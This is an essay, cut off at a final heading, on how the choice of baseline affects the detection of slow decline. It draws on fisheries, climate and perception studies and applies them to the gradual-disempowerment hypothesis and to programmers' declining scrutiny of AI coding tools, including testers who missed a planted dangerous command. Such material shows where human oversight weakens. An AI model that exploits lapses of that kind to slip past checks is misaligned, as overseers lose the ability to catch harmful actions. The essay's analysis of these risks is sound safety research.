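# Shifting baselines and the choice of reference points for tracking gradual change

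## What is a baseline, and why does the choice matter for slow change?

A baseline, or reference point, is the value or state against which someone judges a measurement. A doctor who weighs a patient at 80 kilograms learns little until she compares that with the patient's weight last year or the range that health authorities recommend. Indicators also need a baseline. An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly to stand for something they cannot observe directly. For example, a price index is an indicator of the cost of living, and the number of insect species in a stream is one of the stream's health.

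The choice of baseline matters most when change is slow. If a stream loses its fish overnight, a comparison with almost any earlier date will show the loss. A decline of 1% or 2% a year can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and it becomes visible only when somebody compares the present with a point far enough in the past. People and organisations tend to move that point forward as time passes, often for sensible reasons. Ecologists have discussed the consequences since the 1990s. A similar question has now come up about artificial intelligence (AI), which is whether people are slowly losing influence over systems that increasingly run on it, and what baseline to use in judging this.

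### Four kinds of reference point

A household that watches its electricity use could judge the meter reading in at least four ways.

A fixed historical baseline comes from one past year or period and then stays unchanged. A household that compares every year with the year it moved in is using one. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, under which participating countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions relative to 1990 levels.

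It could instead compare this year with the average of the previous three, recalculated every January. This is a rolling baseline. Weather services use one too. The World Meteorological Organization recommends moving the 30-year "normal" for temperature and rainfall forward every decade, because farmers and power companies need to plan for the climate they have now (*Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate*, 2021). It keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed period for tracking climate change.

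Suppose the household has bought an electric car and wants to know how much the car has added to its electricity use. It needs a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what the indicator would be now without a given cause. No meter can measure this, so someone has to estimate it from the car's mileage or from similar households without an electric car.

Finally, the household could set a ceiling of 300 kilowatt-hours a month because that is what it can afford. This is a normative target, a level that someone chooses because they judge it good or sufficient, whether or not it ever existed.

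The vocabulary varies between fields. Bull and colleagues use "baseline" only for the fixed historical state and call the broader category "reference frames". *Developing a frame of reference for fisheries management and conservation interventions* describes counterfactuals as "dynamic baselines", which is closer to the broad sense of "baseline".

### One decline and four verdicts

A hypothetical indicator shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year, so its value after $t$ years is $100 \times 0.98^{t}$. An alarm sounds when the loss reaches 20%.

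The alarm goes off in year 12 if the baseline is the starting year, because the indicator falls that year from just above 80 to 78.5.

The alarm never sounds if each year's value is compared with the value ten years earlier. The ratio of $0.98^{t}$ to $0.98^{t-10}$ is $0.98^{10}$, or 0.817, in every year, so the measured loss is always 18.3%, even after a century, when the indicator has fallen to about 13. Any steady decline slower than about 2.2% a year will never trigger this alarm. With a gap of twelve years, the same alarm would sound in year 12 and every year after that, so the result depends entirely on a setting that looks like a technical detail.

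With a target floor of 70, the alarm sounds in year 18, when the indicator drops from 70.9 to 69.5. The floor does not depend on where the indicator began. At the same rate of decline, an indicator that started at 140 would not cross the floor until year 35, while one that started at 65 would set off the alarm on the first day, before any decline.

The counterfactual comparison needs one more assumption, for example that the indicator would have fallen by 1% a year without AI. It would then have stood at 73.97 by year 30, instead of the actual 54.55. Of the 45.45 points lost, 26.03 would have been lost anyway and 19.42 are attributable to AI.

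| Year | Indicator | Loss since the start | Loss over ten years | Level without AI | Shortfall against that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 90.4 | 9.7% |
| 12 | 78.5 | 21.5% | 18.3% | 88.6 | 11.5% |
| 18 | 69.5 | 30.5% | 18.3% | 83.5 | 16.7% |
| 22 | 64.1 | 35.9% | 18.3% | 80.2 | 20.0% |
| 30 | 54.5 | 45.5% | 18.3% | 74.0 | 26.3% |

An alarm based on the shortfall from the AI-free path would sound in year 22, ten years after the alarm based on the starting value. It would also be the least trustworthy of the four, because nobody can observe how fast the decline would have been without AI. If that rate were half a percentage point higher than assumed, at 1.5% a year, AI would account for only 9.0 of the points lost by year 30. If it were half a percentage point lower, at 0.5%, AI would account for 31.5, more than three times as many. Bull and colleagues make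 the general point that counterfactuals are inherently more uncertain than fixed baselines, since they require a prediction as well as a measurement.

These alarms all work correctly, but they measure different things. The fixed baseline shows how far things have moved since the start, and the rolling baseline shows whether they are moving unusually fast. The target shows whether there is enough left, and the counterfactual shows how much of the change a particular cause explains. People make mistakes when they use one of these measures to answer a question that needs another.

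The same conservation policy, applied in the same region, can fail against one baseline and succeed against another. Bull and colleagues modelled biodiversity offsets, schemes in which a developer who destroys habitat pays for gains in habitat elsewhere, with the aim of "no net loss". Measured against a fixed baseline, the schemes were less likely to succeed where biodiversity was already declining, because they had to make up for that decline too. When the team instead compared the outcome with a future without development, the schemes could succeed only where biodiversity was declining, because protecting sites from a decline that would otherwise have reached them counted as a gain.

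A fixed baseline also leaves out any change that happened before it. Suppose monitoring of the invented indicator begins only in year 10, at 81.7. The alarm for a 20% loss from that value then goes off in year 22, when the indicator has lost nearly 36% of its original value. *How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* notes that many biodiversity measures begin in the 1970s, after much extinction had already taken place, and compares the result to a house that loses less with each burglary because less is left to steal. Sinclair, Cortés-Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Broad-scale evaluations of biodiversity change need reference comparisons*, object to the common practice of using the earliest years of a record as the benchmark. In 4,062 records of river invertebrates from 23 European countries, they found that trends depended on how damaged each community already was when its record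 began, as well as on how much it changed afterwards.

### The AI question

The baseline problem matters for AI because of a hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that human influence over the economy, culture and the state could erode step by step as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI seizes power and AI capabilities never jump suddenly. Human influence here means, roughly, how much people's choices and preferences change what these three systems do.

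Kulveit and colleagues argue that such systems serve people partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They think implicit steering matters more. Economies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and customs and ideas need people to carry them, so each has to keep people alive and reasonably willing to take part. In the United States, they note, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, these systems will no longer need people in the same way. Explicit steering will weaken too, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers. They compare this to a state that lives on oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens more than a state that taxes them can.

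A company that keeps close human oversight may lose to a competitor that hands decisions to faster software, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. For example, if governments support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state just as the state depends less on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues published this argument as a position paper at a machine learning conference in July 2025. It rests on incentives and precedent and does not measure a decline already under way, but it implies that any decline would be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about armed forces, where small losses of control might go undetected until people had already ceded authority, and adds that the concept still lacks a clear formal framework.

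For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income alongside the familiar labour share. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of AI spending that no person supervises, and the split of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is made by people and how much by AI, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become, and how well AI systems can sway people emotionally. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

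Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of the systems they hope to measure, "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment", where alignment means how far a system satisfies what people want. A thermometer can be calibrated against freezing water, but nobody has an economy that perfectly serves its people to compare with the real one. Nobody has seen an economy that runs without people either, which the paper suggests is why implicit influence is so easy to overlook. A statistical office could still measure AI's share of national income, given a workable definition, but it could not tell from that figure alone whether 10% was harmless or alarming. Kulveit and colleagues leave the thresholds as a research question.

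Several of their metrics also measure how much AI is present rather than how much influence people have lost. A firm might use AI in every decision and still leave the choice with its staff. One could imagine an indicator closer to the hypothesis, such as the share of a bank's lending decisions in which a person's judgement could have changed the outcome. That share would include decisions by a loan officer who reads the file and has the authority and time to overrule the software, even if she always agreed with it. It would exclude decisions signed by an employee who has to confirm whatever the software recommends.

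If the share begins at 90% and falls by 2% a year, it will be 49% after thirty years. A director who compared each year's figure with the one from ten years before would see the same 18.3% decline every time, and might well come to regard it as normal.

### Why measurement cannot settle the choice

Before anyone picks a baseline for the bank, someone has to decide what the indicator should count. Say the bank makes 1,000 lending decisions a year and a person could have changed 900 of them. It then launches small automatic overdrafts, which add another 1,000 decisions that no employee sees. The share of decisions a person could have changed falls from 90% to 45%, although the same 900 remain open to human judgement. Whether human influence has halved or stayed the same depends on how much a fifty-pound overdraft should count relative to a mortgage. Jones and Cuypers (2025), in *Marine constraints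 as philosophical opportunities*, point to a similar choice in measuring inflation, where economists consider what affects human wellbeing when they select the goods to include.

Choosing a baseline also requires a judgement that better records do not remove. Jones and Cuypers give the example of coral reefs, which have changed throughout their history, with or without people. At times, sponges or microbes dominated them. If a reef returned to such a state, hardly any conservationist would call it restored, because it would not support the fish and corals that people value. The history shows a range of past states, but somebody still has to decide which of them counts as undamaged. Bull and colleagues say that the choice of reference frame is "ultimately a value judgment".

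Choosing a baseline for the bank requires judging whose influence was worth having. If loan officers in the starting year used their discretion to turn away applicants from one part of town, using that year as the baseline treats their power to do so as something to preserve. The applicants might prefer a target that guaranteed them a person to appeal to, which the bank may never have offered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that assessing a loss of human influence across civilisation requires a similar judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

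Facts still limit what anyone can sensibly choose. Bull and colleagues argue that once someone proposes a reference frame, scientists can work out whether an objective is achievable and what would affect it, and that a useful frame has to account for trends already under way. The bank can check its archives for whether its share was falling before it bought any AI, but not for whether that earlier fall was a loss.

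People who don't choose a baseline still use one by default. Bull and colleagues observe that people often implicitly judge a conservation project against conditions on the day it began. When there is no start date, people tend to compare the present with what they remember. If each generation remembers a worse state than the last, the baseline declines along with the thing being measured. Ecologists call this shifting baseline syndrome.

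## Do people lose sight of earlier conditions?

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named shifting baseline syndrome in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that fisheries scientists judge changes against the stocks they find at the start of their careers, which are already smaller than the ones their predecessors started with. Each generation may measure the losses of its own working life quite accurately, but nobody adds these losses together. As a result, the profession slowly gets used to the disappearance of species and sets its recovery targets too low.

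Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as evidence. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

*The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers had cited Pauly's essay 1,560 times by March 2023. It also describes a forerunner from 1903, when H. C. Dannevig, who supervised fisheries investigations in Australia, examined fishers' answers about whether Murray cod had become scarcer. The answers changed gradually and evenly with the fishers' age. Dannevig took this pattern as evidence about the fish supply, while researchers since Pauly have mostly taken it as evidence about people's perceptions. Much of the difficulty in this literature arises because the pattern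 could be either.

The psychologist Peter Kahn and his co-author Batya Friedman came to a similar idea by interviewing 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades in a poor part of Houston, Texas. They reported the interviews in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995). Kahn later told Venkatesh, in *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, that the children generally understood what air pollution was but did not think Houston had a problem with it. By his account, Houston was then the most polluted city in the United States. In *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, Kahn (2002) called the problem environmental generational amnesia, meaning that each generation takes the environment of its childhood as normal, however damaged it already is.

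The Houston interviews illustrate this idea but don't test it well. All the interviewees were children, so there was no older generation to compare them with. Also, a child who has never lived elsewhere could misjudge Houston's air even if it had been equally dirty for a century.

### Telling forgetting from other mistakes

In 2009 Sarah Papworth and her co-authors set out what researchers must show to claim they have found shifting baseline syndrome. The environment must really have changed, and the changes that people perceive must be consistent with the records. If older or more experienced people then describe the past differently from younger ones, the cause may be generational amnesia, in which younger people do not know about the earlier conditions that older people knew. If people wrongly believe that present conditions also held earlier in their own lives, the cause may be personal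 amnesia.

Suppose the number of sparrows in a village has fallen from 400 to 200 over thirty years. A woman of 25 shows generational amnesia if she thinks 200 is the usual number because nobody has told her otherwise. A man of 60 shows personal amnesia if he once noticed the bigger flocks but now believes there were always about 200 sparrows.

Some people forget earlier conditions, while others may never have noticed the decline. Psychologists call the second mistake change blindness. Both mistakes can lead people to answer "about the same as ever" in a questionnaire, but they need different remedies. A diary might help someone who would otherwise forget, but not someone who never noticed a change to record.

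People can also remember a change that never took place, which is called memory illusion. If the village had 200 sparrows all along, a 70-year-old who recalls 400 is mistaken, and the 25-year-old is right. A survey without bird counts would show the same gap between old and young as before, and people could wrongly conclude from it that the young had lost sight of earlier conditions. Papworth and her co-authors therefore insisted on records.

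Three small case studies tested the scheme on hunters in central Africa and on villagers in Yorkshire, England, who were asked about local birds. The Yorkshire survey had only about 50 participants, but it found signs of both kinds of amnesia.

### The gap between old and young

The most striking results come from fishing communities. In Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply for decades, researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations for a study published in 2005. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest did. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common or that sites near the shore had been productive, although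 people still alive could remember both.

The 25-fold difference in best grouper catches must partly reflect time at sea. A fisher with forty years at sea has had many more chances of a record day than one with five, so his best catch would probably be larger even if grouper had remained equally abundant. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The gaps in the young fishers' knowledge are better evidence for generational amnesia, because the missing information existed but had not reached them.

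*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes a similar gap further north, where older fishers reported a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did. But a fisher born in 1980 cannot remember 1970, so his answer shows what he has heard or guessed, and may show little about what he thinks the sea ought to contain.

A case from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil comes closer to Pauly's argument. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers using beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited. Beginners knew the shark was scarce but thought it was naturally rare.

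Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, examined how common such gaps are. They collected 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 measures of how people of different ages, or with different lengths of experience, perceived their environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in 9, while the other 13 were unclear or contradictory. Older people therefore held the higher baseline in 86% of the 64 classifiable measures (95% confidence interval 75% to 93%). If age made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Including the 13 unclear measures in the total lowers the share to 71%.

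This is good evidence of the direction of the difference, but no evidence of its size. Soga and Gaston used vote counting, which counts each measure once regardless of how many people were surveyed or how large the gap was, because the studies were too different to combine in any other way. The sizes reported in individual studies varied enormously. In Alaska, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and supply was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones, while some climate surveys found almost no difference.

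The studies were also fairly weak. They averaged 2.0 out of 5 for quality, which Soga and Gaston class as a moderate risk of bias, and only half considered even one other factor, such as gender, that might account for the results. On the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, 22 of 23 measures showed the expected gap, but Soga and Gaston suspect that researchers in this field went looking for an effect of age and may not have published when they found none. The results on climate change, which make up more than half of the collection, are more mixed, with 24 of 31 measures in the expected direction and another 11 unclear.

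Another difficulty is that the studies measured different things. Some asked people what conditions they considered normal or healthy. Others asked how much change people had perceived, which Soga and Gaston accept is a more indirect test. A farmer who has worked through forty years of warming will probably report more change than one who has worked through ten, even if they agree about what a normal summer is.

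Most of the studies also lacked precise local records, so Soga and Gaston could not estimate how much memory illusion had contributed. They think it probably mattered little, because nearly all the surveys took place where the environment was deteriorating. That seems a reasonable defence of the older people's belief that things had got worse, but it doesn't show that they accurately remembered how much had changed.

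### Comparing memories with records

A few researchers have compared what people remember with what monitoring found, and their results fit less well with the simple account that people lose sight of earlier conditions. Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues surveyed 311 people who lived or worked in the Black Forest in southern Germany, or used to, for *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?* Respondents were shown a list of eight kinds of tree and ten kinds of bird. For each one they recognised, they rated how its abundance had changed since they were 18, on a five-step scale from strong decline to strong increase. The researchers then compared the 4,095 answers with forestry statistics and bird records going back to the 1960s.

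Respondents were wrong 66% of the time. In roughly 30% of answers they reported no change where the records showed one. Munteanu and colleagues put another 22% down to shifted baselines, by which they mean that people noticed a change but got its size or direction wrong. (The count they give for this, 1,110 answers, would make it 27%.)

The 66% is less bad than it sounds, because somebody who correctly noticed an increase but misjudged its size could still count as wrong. For trees, the researchers treated any change of more than 5% in the area covered as real, but a person walking in the woods would probably not notice that beech had spread by 6% since her youth.

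Respondents in the Black Forest were better at recognising declines than increases, and they also tended to perceive declines where none had happened. Many missed the increase in blackbirds, whose numbers had more than tripled since the 1960s. These results fit poorly with the view that shifting baseline syndrome is a general tendency to overlook loss, since respondents, if anything, erred towards pessimism.

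Respondents did miss some very large losses, though. The capercaillie, a big forest grouse, had declined by 73%, and respondents judged its trend comparatively well. The fieldfare, a thrush, had declined by 93%, but this was among the changes they were most likely to miss. Munteanu and colleagues found that local media had covered the capercaillie a lot and the fieldfare hardly at all since 2000. They did not formally test whether coverage was linked to accuracy, and people who said they relied on the media were not noticeably more accurate. If publicity does help, many people would be learning about slow declines from other people's counts rather than from their own memories.

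Age made almost no difference to accuracy. That result counts against the idea that older people are better witnesses, but it provides little evidence about generational amnesia, because respondents judged only changes during their own adult lives. There are other reasons for caution. The survey is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and its respondents were volunteers who may have been unusually interested in nature. The bird records covered the whole state of Baden-Württemberg, relied partly on expert opinion and had to be extrapolated for roughly the last decade.

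*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from Qunli New Town, a district in Harbin, China, where developers replaced farmland, fishponds and marsh with a city and restoration projects followed. Official documents record 79 fish species in the local river in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 by 2020. Gao and colleagues interviewed 42 people and analysed an online survey of 1,018. Most respondents correctly described how green space, water quality and the number of fish species had changed since they first knew the area.

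Part of this accuracy may be coincidence. Respondents generally tended to say that things had improved. Conditions began to improve around 2009, so anyone who arrived later would be right to say so, whether they had observed the improvement or were just optimistic. The same answer was wrong for people who had known the area before 2009, and Gao and colleagues classify it as personal amnesia. They also checked answers against official documents that were sparse, though the best available.

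The year in which people in Harbin first knew the place predicted how much they knew about it, but their age did not. A student who grew up beside the old town could know more about it than a retired engineer who had just moved in. This may explain much of the disagreement between the Harbin survey and the studies of fishers. In a fishing village where most people start work young and stay, older people nearly always have more experience, so a survey will find that they know more. In a new town full of migrants, older people have not necessarily known the place longer.

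In Harbin, people who were more educated, were more interested in nature or spent longer on each visit also tended to know more about the area's past. Those who got their information from state-run television knew less. One interviewee, a 28-year-old bank clerk, had learned from television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century, which was untrue. She had acquired a false baseline from a source she trusted, rather than forgetting earlier conditions.

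A 2021 study by Jones, Turvey and Papworth bears more directly on policy because it examined how managers of nature reserves in the United Kingdom perceived targets for bird populations. If younger managers had lower baselines, they might aim for fewer birds, much as Pauly feared that younger fisheries scientists would aim for fewer fish. Alleway and colleagues cite the study as a case in which shifting baselines had little or no influence, and Soga and Gaston mention it as an exception to their warning about unambitious targets. One possible reason for this result is that reserve managers work with counts and written plans, and so depend less on memory. If so, the result may not apply to organisations that keep no such records.

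### Knowing less and accepting less

It is fairly well established that younger or less experienced people often know less about earlier conditions, at least where older people have lived through more of the change. There is limited evidence for the stronger claim behind shifting baseline syndrome, that each generation also accepts worse conditions than the last.

People can be unaware of a loss without approving of it. Most of the children in Houston thought that polluting a waterway was morally wrong but, by Kahn's account, were mistaken about how well their own city met that strict standard. In principle, a generation could know less about the past than its parents and still demand better conditions than they did. Soga and Gaston left out studies that measured only people's support for environmental action, to avoid confusing attitudes with baselines. That was sensible, but it means their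 synthesis cannot show whether people with lower baselines also accept worse conditions.

None of their 73 studies followed a population over time, either. Each compared people of different ages at a single moment. A gap between old and young in one year may mean that the population's standards are declining as younger people replace older ones. But if people learn about the past as they grow older, the same gap could recur in every survey while the average stays the same. To tell which is happening, researchers would need, for instance, to ask 30-year-olds what a healthy river contains and ask a new group of 30-year-olds the same question twenty years later, with records of the river from both dates.

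This suggests that the longest-serving loan officers at the bank whose lending decisions were slowly passing to software are worth asking about how much discretion the job used to carry. They will probably know more than the recruits, but the bank could check their memories only against its files.

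## How quickly do changed conditions come to seem normal?

People's idea of normal can also shift within a few years, long before one generation replaces another. The surveys Soga and Gaston collected could not show how fast this happens, but two climate studies estimated the speed from what people wrote at the time. One found a baseline of only a few years, and the other found a baseline of about a generation.

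### Talking about the weather

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter as a record of the weather people find worth mentioning. They collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those containing weather words for each county and week.

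The fixed reference was each county's average temperature in the same week of the year during 1981–1990. Since then, some places and seasons had warmed a lot, while others had hardly changed or had cooled. If people judge the weather against recent years, a bitterly cold week in January should cause less talk in a county that has just had several cold Januaries than in one that hasn't. If they judge it against the distant past, it should cause as much talk in both.

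Moore and colleagues related the amount of talk about weather on Twitter each week to how far that week's temperature departed from the 1980s reference, and to the departures in the same week over the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold increased weather talk, but similar cold two to eight years earlier reduced it. After more than five consecutive years of unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it.

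Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but this result is less certain. It comes from hot, humid weeks, and when the team included drier places, the effect shrank and became more uncertain. The estimate of two to eight years is therefore based on cold weather.

Moore and colleagues express this baseline as a weighted average, $B_t = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k T_{t-k}$, where $T_{t-k}$ is the temperature anomaly $k$ years ago. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are largest for two to four years ago. Like any rolling baseline, it rises at the same rate as a steady trend, so the gap between the present and the baseline stays equal to the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the remembered years. If a county warms by 0.05°C a year and the remembered years are four years old on average, each year will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after fifty years have added 2.5°C.

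Ordinary variation between years can easily hide a gap that small. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate this century under high emissions. On average, 26% of years were cooler than people would have come to expect.

People might stop mentioning unusual weather because they have adapted to it, for example by buying better heating or air conditioning, or because it no longer surprises them, even though it bothers them as much as before. To distinguish between these explanations, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made this mood more negative. If people had adapted, the effect should have weakened in places with repeated exposure, but the researchers found no sign of this, even after five to ten years. They concluded that people had got used to the extremes without adapting to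 them.

This is a clever test, but mood on Twitter is only one of the things that weather affects. Air conditioning could prevent deaths in a heatwave without improving anyone's mood. People who have stopped tweeting about mild winters may still know that winters used to be colder. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change varied between counties with the temperature relative to the recent baseline, even after they accounted for warming since the 1980s, but they describe this as an initial result. They also warn that floods, storms and wildfires may be harder to get used to than changes in average temperature.

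### Four centuries of wet and dry years

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, looked for a shifting baseline in northern China between 1470 and 1900. The team graded chroniclers' descriptions of droughts, floods and good harvests on a five-step scale from severely dry to severely wet, then compared 208 years of grades with a series built from tree rings. Tree rings reflect summer rainfall and river flow regardless of what people at the time expected.

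Song and colleagues then re-standardised the tree-ring series by replacing each year's value $x_t$ with $(x_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the most recent $w$ years. In the new series, a summer with average rainfall for the whole period counts as dry if the previous thirty years were wet. If chroniclers judged each year against their own experience, their grades should match this series better than the original. The value of $w$ that gives the closest match should show roughly how far back their baseline went.

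The match improved, generally with windows of 20 to 40 years, but the correlations are modest. Song and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two records agree, across all possible pairs of years, on which year was wetter. Before re-standardisation τ was 0.19. Ignoring ties, the records therefore agreed on about 59.5% of pairs. Over the whole period, the best window raised τ by 5.37%, to about 0.20, or agreement on about 60% of pairs. When the team analysed 200-year segments separately, the best window averaged 33 years and the largest improvement was 19.65%, which would raise a τ of 0.19 only to about 0.23.

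Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tree rings, whose correlation with measured rainfall over 1901–2000 was only τ = 0.21. The chroniclers' records matched the tree rings almost as well as modern instruments did. The segments overlap heavily and each contains only about 100 usable years, so some of the larger improvement could come from picking, out of many segments, the one that happened to match best. The people who graded the archives could also see the tree-ring series, which could have unconsciously biased their grades.

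Song and colleagues supported their interpretation with a simulation. Simulated observers who judged each year against their own lives reproduced the pattern, with the best match at a window of about a generation. Observers who compared each year with the whole shared archive did not reproduce it. Generational amnesia could therefore produce the pattern, but the best window depended almost entirely on the observers' lifespan, which the team had to assume.

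The two studies need not contradict each other, because Moore and colleagues measured whether people mention a chilly week, while Song and colleagues measured how severe a year seemed to a chronicler. A farmer might stop talking about dry springs after five of them and still judge a drought against the worst one he had lived through.

The methods also limited what each study could find. Moore and colleagues looked back only 15 years, so they could not have detected a baseline of 33 years. Song and colleagues had one value per year, so a five-year window gave them a very noisy mean and standard deviation. Short windows would therefore have performed badly even if chroniclers had short memories. Neither number is a general rate of forgetting that could be applied to AI.

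### Rare cases and yes-or-no data

People's definition of what they are counting can also change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces and unethical requests became rare, participants began to object to harmless ones. The effect occurred even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

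The effect is sometimes small and sometimes reversed. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people's idea of mental illness also widened as symptoms became rarer, but with small effect sizes. In many search tasks, people instead report fewer targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of spotting cancerous blood cells, reports that the direction can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right.

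People could miss a loss of human influence if their idea of what counts as a human decision widens. Suppose an auditor at the bank marks which lending decisions a person really made. As such decisions become rare, she might start to include cases in which an employee only glanced at the software's recommendation. The share she reports would then fall more slowly than the true share. This is speculation, since nobody in these experiments judged human influence. But auditors who rarely learn whether they classified a case correctly would find it hard to notice that their standard had shifted.

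The way people present a trend also affects how large it looks. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 766 people a graph of eighty years of winters in a fictional town. Some saw the average winter temperature, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends in both kinds of graph were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the town as more affected by climate change (7.5 against 6.6, or about 0.4 standard deviations). The gap was similar with records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7).

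The yes-or-no graphs had their effect partly by creating an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment with 392 people, 73% of those who saw lake data thought there had been a sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though the underlying trend was gradual in both. Liu and colleagues explain this with a statistical model that estimates the year when a series changed. A gradual shift in temperatures can fit the model as ordinary variation around an average, but with yes-or-no data the model more readily identifies a year when the odds of freezing seem to have jumped. People who thought they had seen a jump also rated the impact higher.

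Emotion explained some of the difference when the trend was weak. The same data had less effect when the labels said "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" instead of whether the lake froze. Participants saw all eighty years at once, so the experiments don't show whether yes-or-no data would stop people from getting used to a change as they lived through it. A bank could still try reporting whether each branch has anyone who can overrule the software. This might help more people notice the decline, but it might also lead them to look for a single decision that caused it when there was none.

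### Users who stop checking AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from programmers who use Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, it asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users reach the higher rate after around 750 sessions.

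This looks like normalisation, but experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, while an experienced user lets the tool work and steps in when something goes wrong. That would explain both numbers, but then a rise in interruptions doesn't prove that people are watching more closely. Some users may also just have changed a default setting they had never liked.

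Trust could also have grown because the tool improved, in which case heavier reliance would not necessarily mean that people had lowered their standards. Among Anthropic's staff, the tool's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A third possible explanation is selection. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February must have averaged more than four a day. Programmers who disliked or distrusted the tool had probably left long before reaching 750 sessions, so the average could rise with experience even if no individual user changed.

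Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Habituation at the Gate* by following the same 400 programmers as they repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. From the earlier half of each programmer's reviews to the later half, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last.

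In the same software projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same AI reviews, found no clear trend for human-written changes, but that also counts against a general increase in leniency.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have approved more while inspecting just as carefully, and so would not have commented less. But better code could also explain both trends, because it gives reviewers more reason to approve and less to comment on. All four of the main AI tools received updates during 2025, so although the changes did not get smaller, they could have contained fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of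 code quality, and without one they cannot rule out that the rise in approval was entirely rational.

Separating normalisation from justified trust requires keeping the quality of the AI's work constant and seeing whether people still check it less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Paid testers became worse at catching a planted dangerous command as they approved more prompts, although the company published the experiment to justify replacing those prompts with an automated check.

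That experiment measured fatigue within a single session, which may wear off overnight. It doesn't show a change in what people consider normal over months or years. The approval rates don't show this either, because nobody asked these programmers how much checking they thought AI's work ought to get. A programmer who now approves everything might remember how carefully he used to check, and intend to start again if the tool fails.

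## Can surveys separate real change from changed standards?

A researcher could ask the programmers whether they check AI's work less carefully than they did two years ago. Pollsters like such questions because one interview seems to reveal a trend that would otherwise take years to measure. But an answer of "about the same" doesn't, on its own, show whether a programmer is right, has forgotten how he used to work, or now counts a quick glance as careful checking.

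### Working backwards from the present

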